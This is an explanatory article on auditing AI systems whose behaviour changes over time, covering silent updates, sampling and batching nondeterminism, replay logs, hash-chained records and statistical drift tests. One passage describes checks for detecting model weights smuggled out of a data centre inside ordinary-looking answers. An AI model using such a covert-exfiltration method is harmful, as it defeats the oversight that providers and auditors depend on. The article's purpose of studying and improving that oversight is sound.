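# Auditing AI Systems Whose Behaviour Changes Over Time

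## What an audit assumes, and what changes in an AI system

Organisations use AI systems to screen job applicants, choose investments and sift intelligence reports, and outsiders audit some of these systems to check that they are fair, safe or accurate. An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor examined it. The organisation then uses the system for months or years, and in that time the system's answers can change even if nobody in the organisation has modified it.

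*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) followed one such system for a year. The system, of a kind that a venture capital fund might run, sent a start-up's pitch and a short founder profile to a language model, which returned a funding decision and an amount in euros. On 14 September 2025, Facchini sent 5,400 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, keeping the pitch the same and varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university. Exactly a year later, Facchini sent byte-identical prompts to the same model under the same dated name, and the pattern of amounts had changed. Founders with French names had received about 0.3 of a standard deviation more than founders with White American names in 2025, but that advantage was gone in 2026. The evidence is stronger for the change in the overall pattern than for any single effect, since no single change passes Facchini's strictest test. Still, if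 a fund had filed the 2025 figures with a regulator, they would no longer have described its system a year later, even though the fund had changed nothing in its own software.

### What an audit takes for granted

In an audit, someone who did not build a system examines it against a stated standard and produces evidence that others rely on. Some definitions are wider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, includes an organisation's records, activities and claims as well as its technology. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) covers a company's audits of itself ("first party") and of its suppliers ("second party"), as well as certification and statutory audits by outsiders ("third party"). But a self-audit gives little assurance to anyone who does not already trust the company, and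 the hard questions about change arise when outsiders have to rely on the result.

The stated standard can determine the outcome of an audit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American criminal courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica argued that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. The developer answered that the program met a different standard, under which a given score means the same risk in every group. More testing would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what fairness required.

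The evidence available to an auditor depends on their access to the system. A company's own staff can usually inspect the model and its training ("white-box" access). A trusted third party may get documents and some controlled testing, while outside researchers and ordinary users can only send inputs and read outputs ("black-box" access). Facchini had black-box access, as do most organisations that buy a model as a service.

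Every audit result, as Facchini puts it, assumes that the system persists under the name the auditor used for it. Auditors seldom write this assumption down. A financial auditor signs off the accounts of a year that is already over, and those accounts stay as they are, whereas an AI auditor tests a system that keeps running after the test. The assumption mostly holds for software that an organisation builds and runs itself, because the organisation decides when to change it. If another company runs the model, that company decides. New York City nonetheless lets an employer use one independent bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year.

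An audit result's temporal validity is the period during which it accurately describes the system in use. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw the finding automatically when a key condition fails.

### How a language model produces an answer

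A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Training sets the weights. The company that runs the model, called the provider, then releases a snapshot, which is a fixed version with its own identifier, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The provider may also offer an alias, a model name that it can point to a different snapshot at any time. Most organisations never hold the weights. Their software sends requests to the provider over the internet through an interface called an API.

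When an analyst at the fund types a question, the fund's application prefaces it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the analyst usually does not see. If the application uses retrieval, it also searches a document store or the web and adds the passages it finds to the text. It may also give the model tools, such as a calculator or a database query, which the model can call before it answers. The application then sends all of this to the provider, along with a model name.

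The provider's software looks up which snapshot the name stands for and routes the request to one of many machines and, in some products, to one of several models. The model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. A safety filter may check the result before the analyst sees it.

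Because the system draws its answers at random, "the same behaviour" has to be defined in terms of probabilities. Let $P_t(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the system returns answer $y$ to input $x$ on date $t$. A system has fixed behaviour if $P_t$ is the same at every date. This includes a system that always gives the same answer to a given input, in which case that answer has probability 1. Run-to-run variation means differences between answers to the same input when nothing in the system has changed, so that all of them come from one $P_t$. Behavioural change is a change in $P_t$ between two dates. One answer from last year and one from today are not enough to distinguish behavioural change from run-to-run variation, which is why Facchini needed thousands of requests on each occasion.

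### Five places where behaviour can change

Random sampling can change an AI system's answers even when nothing else changes. In October 2024, a New York judge hearing a dispute over a family trust asked Microsoft's Copilot how much an investment in a certain index fund would have been worth if held from the end of 2004 to January 2021. According to ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*, he entered the question on three computers and got $949,070, $948,209 and $951,000. The period had already ended, so there was one right answer, and the three figures were within 0.3 per cent of one another. Sampling produces this kind of variation, though nobody established that it was the only cause here. Users cannot always reduce the randomness. For example, OpenAI's API *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as a model that does not accept a custom temperature, the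 setting that controls randomness.

The serving machinery, meaning the hardware and software that run the weights, can also change. On 3 February 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 ran about 40 per cent faster with unchanged weights, which does not by itself show that any answers changed. A repair on 25 September did change answers. OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, kept the model names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Hosting companies can also run identical weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and can affect the output. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Together AI served OpenAI's openly published gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format, which it disclosed, while Groq did not disclose the precision it used.

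Third, the model version can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered models under the name deepseek-chat continuously since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. Even a name that includes a version number may start to point to a different model. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, one of several replacements that Facchini recorded.

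The form of a model name doesn't show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic uses claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same form, denotes a single fixed snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that the second name is a moving pointer. Abraham and Bucknall list it among aliases in one passage but treat its generation as fixed in another.

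Changes of this sort are a problem for auditors especially when they are silent. A silent update is a change to a deployed system's behaviour that is not publicly tied to both a named version and a date. On 24 November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it had updated chat-latest, an alias for the newest model in ChatGPT. The announcement has a date but names no snapshot, so on a strict reading the update was still silent.

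The fourth place where a system can change is in the components around the model: the system prompt, the retrieval index, the tools, the routing rules and the filters. Since 30 October 2026, developers who use OpenAI's service for agents (systems in which a model works through a task with tools) have been able to replace the tool list in the middle of a session, so the model may have access to a database at one step and not at the next. The same model can also sit behind different filters. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies content filtering to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not apply that filtering. They add that current rules apply mainly to the model, although many changes happen in the components around it. The organisation under audit often makes these changes itself, and an employee who rewrites two lines of the system prompt may not think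 of it as altering an audited system.

The last component that can change is learned state, which is whatever a system stores from use and draws on later, such as memory entries or updated weights. If a partner at the fund tells its assistant in March that the firm has lost interest in education start-ups, and the assistant saves the remark, the same education pitch may get a smaller offer in April. This can happen without a provider releasing anything or an engineer editing the system. Since April 2026, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents has let developers control when an agent creates memories and where it keeps them, which also gives an auditor something specific to request.

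Apart from all five, the world that the system describes may change while the system does not. Unlike the answer to the judge's question about 2004 to 2021, the right answer to a question about what the fund is worth today will change over the next ten years. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, warns managers in a guide to AI that a model built on data from one time may not give relevant outputs later. Vadlamani and colleagues add that users change their behaviour in response to what a system tells them. An audit of accuracy can therefore go out of date even if the system has not changed, and a system that gives a new answer to an old question may be correctly reflecting a change in the world.

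### Replaying, retracing and predicting

People who complain that a changing system cannot be audited may be worried about different problems. An engineer investigating a bad answer wants to reproduce it. A judge deciding whether to accept a figure wants to know what it is based on, and an employer who will use a hiring tool for the next year wants to know how it will treat the next applicant.

Replay means running a past input again under the recorded conditions to obtain the same output. It requires the exact prompt, settings, software and snapshot. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed for the random draw reduces variation within one snapshot, but as Abraham and Bucknall point out, neither keeps the snapshot available. Retracing means checking each recorded step from sources through assumptions and inferences to a conclusion. Prediction means making a claim about answers the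 system has not yet given. If the system samples its answers, that claim can only be about their distribution.

The judge in the New York trust case tested Copilot because an expert witness had used it to calculate damages. The court could neither replay nor retrace his calculation. Rivkin Radler's *Courts Beginning to Set Standards for Evidence Relying upon Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the expert could not recall what he had typed, and did not know which sources Copilot had relied on or how it had reached its figure. A saved prompt would have helped the court replay the calculation but not retrace it. Even if the fund ran a model on its own machines, logged everything and reproduced last year's offer to the euro, it would still be unable to explain the offer. CREST notes more generally that users can be certain of an AI system's output but rarely of how the system produced it,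 which makes the process hard to defend under challenge.

Retracing can also work when replay is no longer possible. Suppose an analyst wrote an intelligence report with the help of a model that its provider has since retired. The report may still list its sources, its assumptions and the alternatives the analyst rejected, and a reviewer can check whether each source supports the claim based on it. Professional standards for analysts already include much of this. Such a report contains a structured explanation, which always has the same parts, such as claim, sources, assumptions, alternatives and confidence. When the model itself writes the explanation, its faithfulness also matters, meaning the degree to which it reflects what produced the answer. A reviewer may find every step of an argument sound and still not know whether the model used that argument to reach its answer.

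Finally, an auditor can predict a system's behaviour without reproducing or explaining it. In Facchini's data, founders from elite universities got more money in all sixteen runs, across models from five providers. From that pattern, an auditor could have predicted that the next model would probably favour a Harvard graduate too. The size of the advantage was harder to predict. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations, and for one OpenAI model the estimate halved within five weeks.

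## Why the same question gets different answers, and what it takes to reproduce one

An engineer who sends last year's question to last year's model snapshot may still get a different answer. This can happen because the model samples its answers randomly, because of rounding in the provider's arithmetic, or because the original input contained something the engineer did not know about. These causes need different remedies.

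### From scores to tokens

Before the software draws a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose the venture capital fund's model has only two tokens to choose between, "invest" and "decline", and "invest" scores one unit higher. The formula then reduces to $1/(1+e^{-1/T})$. "Invest" has probability 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5, and its probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

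At temperature 1, two runs would make the same choice between "invest" and "decline" about 61 per cent of the time. If an answer contained ten such independent choices, two runs would agree on all ten less than 1 per cent of the time. Many of the differences would be trivial, such as "but" in place of "however", so anyone comparing answers has to decide whether the wording matters or only the conclusion. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

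The software makes the draw using a pseudo-random number generator, which produces a long list of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always produces the same list. In the two-token example, the software might pick "invest" if the next number on the list, which lies between 0 and 1, is below 0.73, and "decline" otherwise. A fixed seed should therefore make a sampled answer repeatable if the probabilities are exactly the same each time, but in practice they often differ slightly.

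### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical text

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. If a machine that keeps three significant figures adds 4 to 1000, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 plus 8 rounds to 1010. The GPUs that run language models keep more digits, but the order of addition affects their results in the same way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, demonstrates this with a list of eight numbers. Adding them in 10,000 shuffled orders gave 102 different totals.

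Batching can change the order of addition. To save money, a provider's server processes requests from many customers together, and the size of the batch varies with traffic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains what happens to a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in the batch, the GPU splits it between two processors to keep both busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds each one from left to right. Both methods are correct, but the totals can differ in the last digit. The fund's answer may therefore depend on how busy the server was, although nothing from other customers' questions leaks into it.

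Another common explanation among engineers is that a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, so the sums come out differently each time (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*). Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly wrong for language models, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time. A later experiment supports this argument. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each test sequence alone twice before running it in a batch, and in every valid test the two solo runs chose exactly the same tokens. This helps auditors, because a provider can control how its server handles batches.

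Under greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the output only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared 32,640 token choices made by a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, when it processed inputs alone and in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of them, or 0.19 per cent. In all 62 cases, the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. At temperature 1, a gap of that size would split the probability between two tokens about 51 to 49. Only 4.3 per cent of all the choices were that close.

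One changed token can change the rest of an answer, because the model reads its own earlier output when it computes the next token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again under ordinary batching, and compared the 512-token answers. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched throughout. After diverging, most pairs never matched again for more than a few tokens at a time.

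*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding also matters above temperature 0, because small shifts in the probabilities can change which token the software draws. If rounding lowers the probability of "invest" from 0.7311 to 0.7309 and the next random number is 0.7310, the same seed produces "decline" instead.

### How much outputs vary, and what identical outputs cost

Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. The company then replaced the kernels, the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, with batch-invariant ones, which add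 numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

The differences can also affect whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With bfloat16, a common number format that keeps few digits, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME'24 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. That is a large spread, but AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On the much larger MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The two models trained to write out long chains of reasoning generally varied more than the other two, probably because a longer text gives more opportunities for a near-tie.

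Yuan and colleagues could control the hardware, but customers of a hosted model cannot. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds, in which the outputs still diverged, but only at a small number of token positions. Zhao and colleagues cite a less reassuring study by Atıl and colleagues, in which every hosted model varied under nominally deterministic settings. The gap between the best and worst task results available across repeated runs reached 70 per cent. That figure is the maximum, so it doesn't indicate how much a typical task would vary.

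A quick test can easily miss this kind of variation. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, batching eight sequences of 384 tokens changed the gap between the top two scores at 53.5 per cent of steps. With sequences of 512 tokens, the gap never changed at any batch size they tried, because the kernels happened to add in the same order at that length. An auditor who tested only the longer sequences would have concluded that the system was perfectly repeatable.

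Providers can make outputs repeatable, but doing so slows generation, and estimates of the slowdown differ a good deal. On one GPU running Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts in the normal way, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version and 42 after improving one kernel, though it had not tried hard to optimise the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, built on this work. Zhao and colleagues later measured a much larger slowdown on a bigger model with 32 requests in progress, where producing the next token for each request took 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant kernels and 19.4 without.

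Making answers repeatable can also slow the service for customers who did not ask for it. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, all of them had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415. Gond and colleagues propose generating text at full speed, then rechecking recent tokens in groups of fixed size, only for requests that require deterministic output. If the check finds a mismatch, the server goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. In their tests, the server never had to go back for more than half of the requests. They list auditing among the uses that would justify the extra work.

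CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' system, keeps the fast kernels and pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so that the order of addition stays the same. This cut the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. In their test, 32 prompts gave the same output alone and in a batch on each of three large models, but the outputs were at most eight tokens long, and the problem tends to appear after a hundred tokens or more. They also offer a mathematical argument that the output cannot depend on the other requests, provided that the weights, hardware, software and division of work among GPUs stay the same. An auditor who comes back after the provider has bought new GPUs can't rely on that guarantee.

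Another option is to do the arithmetic with more digits. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the 32-bit format FP32 reduced the variation in accuracy to zero or a fraction of a point. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens in FP32, compared with 320 in bfloat16 over the same 32,640 steps. They estimated that FP32 requires roughly twice the memory and computing.

They also trained the model to avoid near-ties by penalising it whenever its top two scores were too close. The share of answers to school mathematics problems that differed at any point between a solo run and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but the model lost between 1.3 and 2.9 points of accuracy. This remedy is awkward for an audited system because the extra training produces a new model, and the old audit may no longer apply to it.

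### Different inputs that look like the same question

The variation described so far occurs when the input stays the same. But people often say they asked "the same question" when the system received different text. Different text is a different $x$, so the answers come from two different distributions, and even a deterministic system could answer differently.

Rewording is the simplest case. A partner at the fund might ask "Should we back this company?" on Monday and "Is there any reason not to back this company?" on Tuesday. The second wording asks for objections, so the model may supply them. Smaller edits, such as the change of a founder's name in Facchini's audit, can also matter. An auditor should measure sensitivity to wording separately, by sending each version many times and comparing the differences between versions with the variation within each.

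The wording can also change without the user seeing it. Before a chat message reaches the model, software wraps it in a template that marks which words came from the user and which from the application. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that identical open models have performed differently on different hosts, and lists differences in templates and numerical precision among the likely reasons.

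Conversation history can also change the answer. A language model does not store earlier messages, so the application sends them again with each new one. The same question is therefore a different input at the start of a conversation than after ten exchanges. If the conversation grows too long, the application may drop or summarise the older part, and the user may not notice. Opening a new conversation removes the effect of the history, and saving the full transcript makes it possible to reproduce that effect.

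A new conversation doesn't remove memory, though, since the assistant may add its saved notes to every later conversation. Two partners could type identical words at the same moment, in new conversations, and get different recommendations because the assistant has saved different notes about them. To rule this out, an auditor has to switch memory off or obtain a copy of the saved entries. If answers to identical text still vary in new conversations with memory off, the remaining possible causes are sampling, rounding and changes inside the system, including the provider's part of it.

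### What a full replay needs

A complete replay has to restore everything that influenced the original answer. The organisation that used the system usually holds only some of it.

| Needed for the replay | Who usually holds it | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The provider, or the organisation itself if it runs an open model | The original probabilities, because a different model answers |
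| Settings, such as temperature and maximum length | The organisation, except for defaults that the provider fills in | The original rule for choosing tokens and ending the answer |
| Complete context: system prompt, template, history and question | The application's developer, with any hidden additions held by the provider | The original question as the model received it |
| Retrieved documents | The organisation or the search service, if either kept copies | The evidence that the model had at the time |
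| Tool results | The organisation or the outside service that ran the tool | The figures that the model used |
| Learned state | Whoever runs the memory or updates the weights | The effect of earlier use, without the effect of later use |
| Seed | The provider, unless the API lets the customer choose it | The particular draw, though not the distribution |
| Numerical code, hardware and batch size | The provider or hosting company | The original result at near-ties |

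The snapshot is the hardest item to replace, and the provider decides how long it stays in service. Anthropic retired Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 3 on 21 July 2025, and its *Release Notes* state that requests to them now return an error. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that on 2 June 2026 the company gave developers until 1 December to stop using its older image models.

Another host sometimes keeps offering a model after its developer retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it from its own API. That helps, but the second host may use different filters or hardware. An organisation that needs to replay answers for years can be sure of having the same snapshot only if it holds a copy of the weights.

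Saved settings can stop working too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returns an error if a request sets both temperature and top_p (a limit that restricts the draw to the likeliest tokens), and Anthropic warns developers moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 that this will break their code. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, says it ignores both settings for Claude Opus 4.7 because the model no longer supports them. A saved request with temperature 0 could therefore produce a sampled answer without an error to alert the engineer. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for that model.

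The organisation needs copies of the documents and tool results the model received. A web address is not enough, since the start-up may have rewritten its website, and a fresh query to a market database will return today's prices. The replay software must also feed the saved results to the model instead of calling the tools again. Otherwise, replaying an agent that sent an email would send it a second time.

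A seed can't make up for a missing snapshot. Suppose the original snapshot gave "invest" a probability of 0.73 and the random number was 0.65, so the software picked "invest". If the provider has since switched to a snapshot that gives "invest" 0.60, the same seed still produces 0.65, but the software now picks "decline". For a single snapshot, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes a related distinction between a seed, which deals with random sampling, and batch-invariant serving, which deals with numerical differences.

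Companies that offer seeds make limited promises about them. OpenAI says in its guide that it makes a "best effort" to return the same result. Its API returns a code called system_fingerprint, which identifies the configuration of the servers and may change a few times a year. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, OpenAI expects outputs to be "mostly" identical. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, describes some variation as "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, especially if the request allows a long answer. An engineer can use the fingerprint to detect that the configuration has changed, but not to restore the old one.

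OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. In a post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer claims that the newer interface has no seed setting and that the older one marks it as deprecated. This is one user's account, but *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for the older interface, says that supported settings can differ between models.

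Without the seed and the numerical code, the engineer can still attempt a partial replay by sending the restored input 100 times and counting how often the original answer appears. If the fund's system offered €200,000 last year and does so again in 40 of the 100 runs, the old offer was an ordinary result for that input. If the offer never appears, the reconstruction may be missing something else, or the original offer may have been a rare result. An answer with a 1 per cent chance fails to appear in 100 runs about 37 per cent of the time.

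### Keeping a log, and checking which model answered

If the organisation saved the original answer, nobody needs to regenerate it to know what it said. A good log records the full input, the documents and tool results, the settings, the model name, the time and the output, and it stays readable after the provider retires the model.

The company that keeps the log may also have a reason to change it, for instance after a rejected founder complains. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. It relies on a hash function $H$, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one letter of the text gives a different code, and with a secure function nobody has a practical way to construct another text with the same code. The software computes a code for each log entry $e_n$ together with the code of the entry before it:

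$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Suppose the fund has made 100 entries and deposits the last code, $h_{100}$, with an outside auditor. If someone at the fund later edits entry 40, the code for entry 40 changes, which changes the code for entry 41, and so on up to entry 100. When the auditor recomputes the chain, the last code no longer matches the deposited one. Without the deposit, an insider who controls every copy could recompute the whole chain and hide the edit. Even with the deposit, the method can't show that an entry was true when the fund wrote it, or that the fund logged every run.

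A log also can't show what would have happened if the input had been different. A founder who suspects that her name cost her money needs someone to run the same pitch again under another name, which requires a working copy of the system. The working copy depends on the log even more than the log depends on it, because an engineer without a log doesn't know what to replay.

The model name is a weak point in most logs because it usually comes from the provider's own response. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine providers and found that none lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the published safety evaluation. If a provider substituted a cheaper model without telling the customer, the customer's log would contain the wrong name even if it were tamper-evident.

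Replicate comes closer than other hosting companies to offering stable versions. It identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash can request the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as proof that stable versions are technically feasible. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the version the hash identifies.

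Verification of inference tries to remove some of that trust by checking the output. A verifier loads the snapshot that supposedly produced the answer and feeds it the original input and the recorded answer. In one pass, the model computes how probable each recorded token was, given the tokens before it. If the verifier also has the seed, it can work out which token the model should have drawn at each position. If the snapshot did produce the answer, the tokens should match almost everywhere, with a few exceptions at near-ties. An answer from a quite different model should show many mismatches.

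*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* develops checks of this kind to detect an attacker smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers. It reports that OpenAI's outputs diverge at only a few positions. This is encouraging for audits, because a check can allow a few mismatches and still detect a crude substitution. A compressed version of the same model would be harder to detect, since most of its probabilities would be close to the original's.

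In this check, unlike in a replay, one flipped token does not spoil the rest of the comparison, because the verifier supplies the recorded token at every step, which keeps the model on the original text. Gond and colleagues also estimate that processing existing tokens in this way is typically ten to a hundred times more efficient than generating them, as a replay does. But the verifier needs the weights, and companies with closed models are unlikely to give those to every customer's auditor. A trusted third party could instead run the check on the provider's premises.

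Other methods keep the weights private. A zero-knowledge proof gives mathematical evidence that the provider ran a particular model. It doesn't reveal the model, but producing it takes far more computing than producing the answer. With hardware attestation, a secure chip signs a statement of which software and weights it has loaded, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. All of these methods address where an answer came from, but they don't check whether it is correct.

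### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make a system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. They must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", the Act's term for certain unplanned changes after a system has gone on the market. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and help the organisation using it carry out its own required monitoring.

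Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

The article does not require a company to keep the snapshot, the seed or the numerical code, or to make the log tamper-evident. A hiring tool could probably comply even if an auditor could not replay any of its decisions. The log may have to contain the applicant's CV and the full prompt, depending on how one reads "traceability", but a company has reasons to store less because those records contain personal data.

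Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use their systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. In New York City, an employer may rely on one bias audit for a year. An employer in Europe that did the same and kept its logs only for the minimum period could delete the records of the first months while still relying on the audit that covered them.

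## How to tell from outside that a system has changed

Suppose the venture capital fund's model returns a yes for a certain pitch 70 per cent of the time. If a partner asks twice, the two answers will differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of the time. If an update then lowers the chance of a yes to 55 per cent, answers from before and after it will differ 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 48 per cent of the time. Since 48 is not much more than 42, one changed answer is almost no evidence of an update. A partner who had put the chance of an update at 10 per cent should raise it to about 11.

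Asking more often helps. Suppose the fund got 70 yeses from 100 runs before the suspected update and gets 55 from 100 runs after it. A two-proportion test divides the difference by the variation that sampling alone would normally produce:

$$z = \frac{0.70 - 0.55}{\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 2.2$$

Here 0.625 is the share of yeses in all 200 runs. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would turn up about 3 per cent of the time, so the p-value is 0.03. The usual convention counts a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference, so by that standard the fund has detected a change.

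That conclusion fails if the pitch was one of 20 questions in the fund's test set. With 20 independent questions and no update, at least one p-value falls below 0.05 about 64 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025, and the pitch's p-value of 0.03 is well above that. If the fund had run each question 200 times on each date and seen the same percentages, the p-value would be about 0.002 and the result would stand, but this would have taken 8,000 requests.

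### The two-sample problem

Let $P$ be the distribution of a system's answers to a question at the time of the audit and $Q$ the distribution now. The auditor has only a sample from each. The null hypothesis is that $P = Q$ for every question in the test set, and the alternative is that they differ for at least one. A test can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a change. The auditor chooses the false-alarm rate in advance, often 5 per cent. The test's power, its chance of detecting a real change, depends on the size of the change and the number of samples. With 100 runs on each date, the fund's test would detect a drop from 70 to 55 per cent only about 59 per cent of the time, or 20 per cent with the Bonferroni correction.

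*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that if $P$ comes from a developer's published weights, the same test shows whether a hosting company is serving that model faithfully. If $P$ comes from the same service at an earlier date, the test shows whether the service has changed.

Longer answers are harder to compare than yes-or-no answers. Llama 3, one of Meta's open models, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so an auditor who collects a few hundred 50-token answers may never see the same one twice. Counting how often each answer occurs is then useless, so the auditor has to measure a simpler property of them.

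One option is to mark the system's answers right or wrong. In 2023, amid online complaints that GPT-4 was getting "dumber", Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several months apart on a range of tasks. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance had improved on some tasks and worsened on others. OpenAI had openly released these as different versions, so the study measured the effect of known updates and did not have to detect a hidden one. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also argued for continuous monitoring, which turned out to be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, a project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

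### Comparing features of the text

To avoid benchmarks, Dima and colleagues asked five OpenAI models for thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features of each text, such as its word count, how positive its wording was and how varied its vocabulary was. An auditor could use the same method to compare one model on two dates.

They compared each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_1(x)$ be the share of texts in the first sample whose value is at most $x$, and $F_2(x)$ the same share in the second. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

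$$D = \max_x \left| F_1(x) - F_2(x) \right|$$

If 40 per cent of last year's reviews had at most 100 words and 52 per cent of this year's do, $D$ is at least 0.12. The test then calculates how often a gap that large would arise by chance in samples of that size. Because it uses the whole distribution, it can detect a change that doesn't affect the average, for instance if a model starts to write more very short reviews and more very long ones. An auditor who tests a dozen features needs the Bonferroni correction here too.

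To check for false alarms, Dima and colleagues split each model's texts in half and compared how predictable the texts in each half were to GPT-2, an older model. The test correctly found no difference for any of the five models. To find the smallest detectable change, they mixed texts from text-davinci-003 with texts from its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, as an auditor might do unknowingly if the provider switched models during collection. With 11,000 texts in each sample, a test based on word count detected a difference of 3 percentage points between mixtures in 97 per cent of comparisons, but never a difference of 2 points. With 22,000 texts, it detected a 2-point difference in 84 per cent of comparisons, but never a 1-point difference.

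Word count probably did so well because the successor's texts were more than two and a half times as long. It would not detect an update that didn't change the length of the texts. Testing all the features together with a Bonferroni correction was almost as sensitive, and the auditor doesn't have to guess which feature an update will affect.

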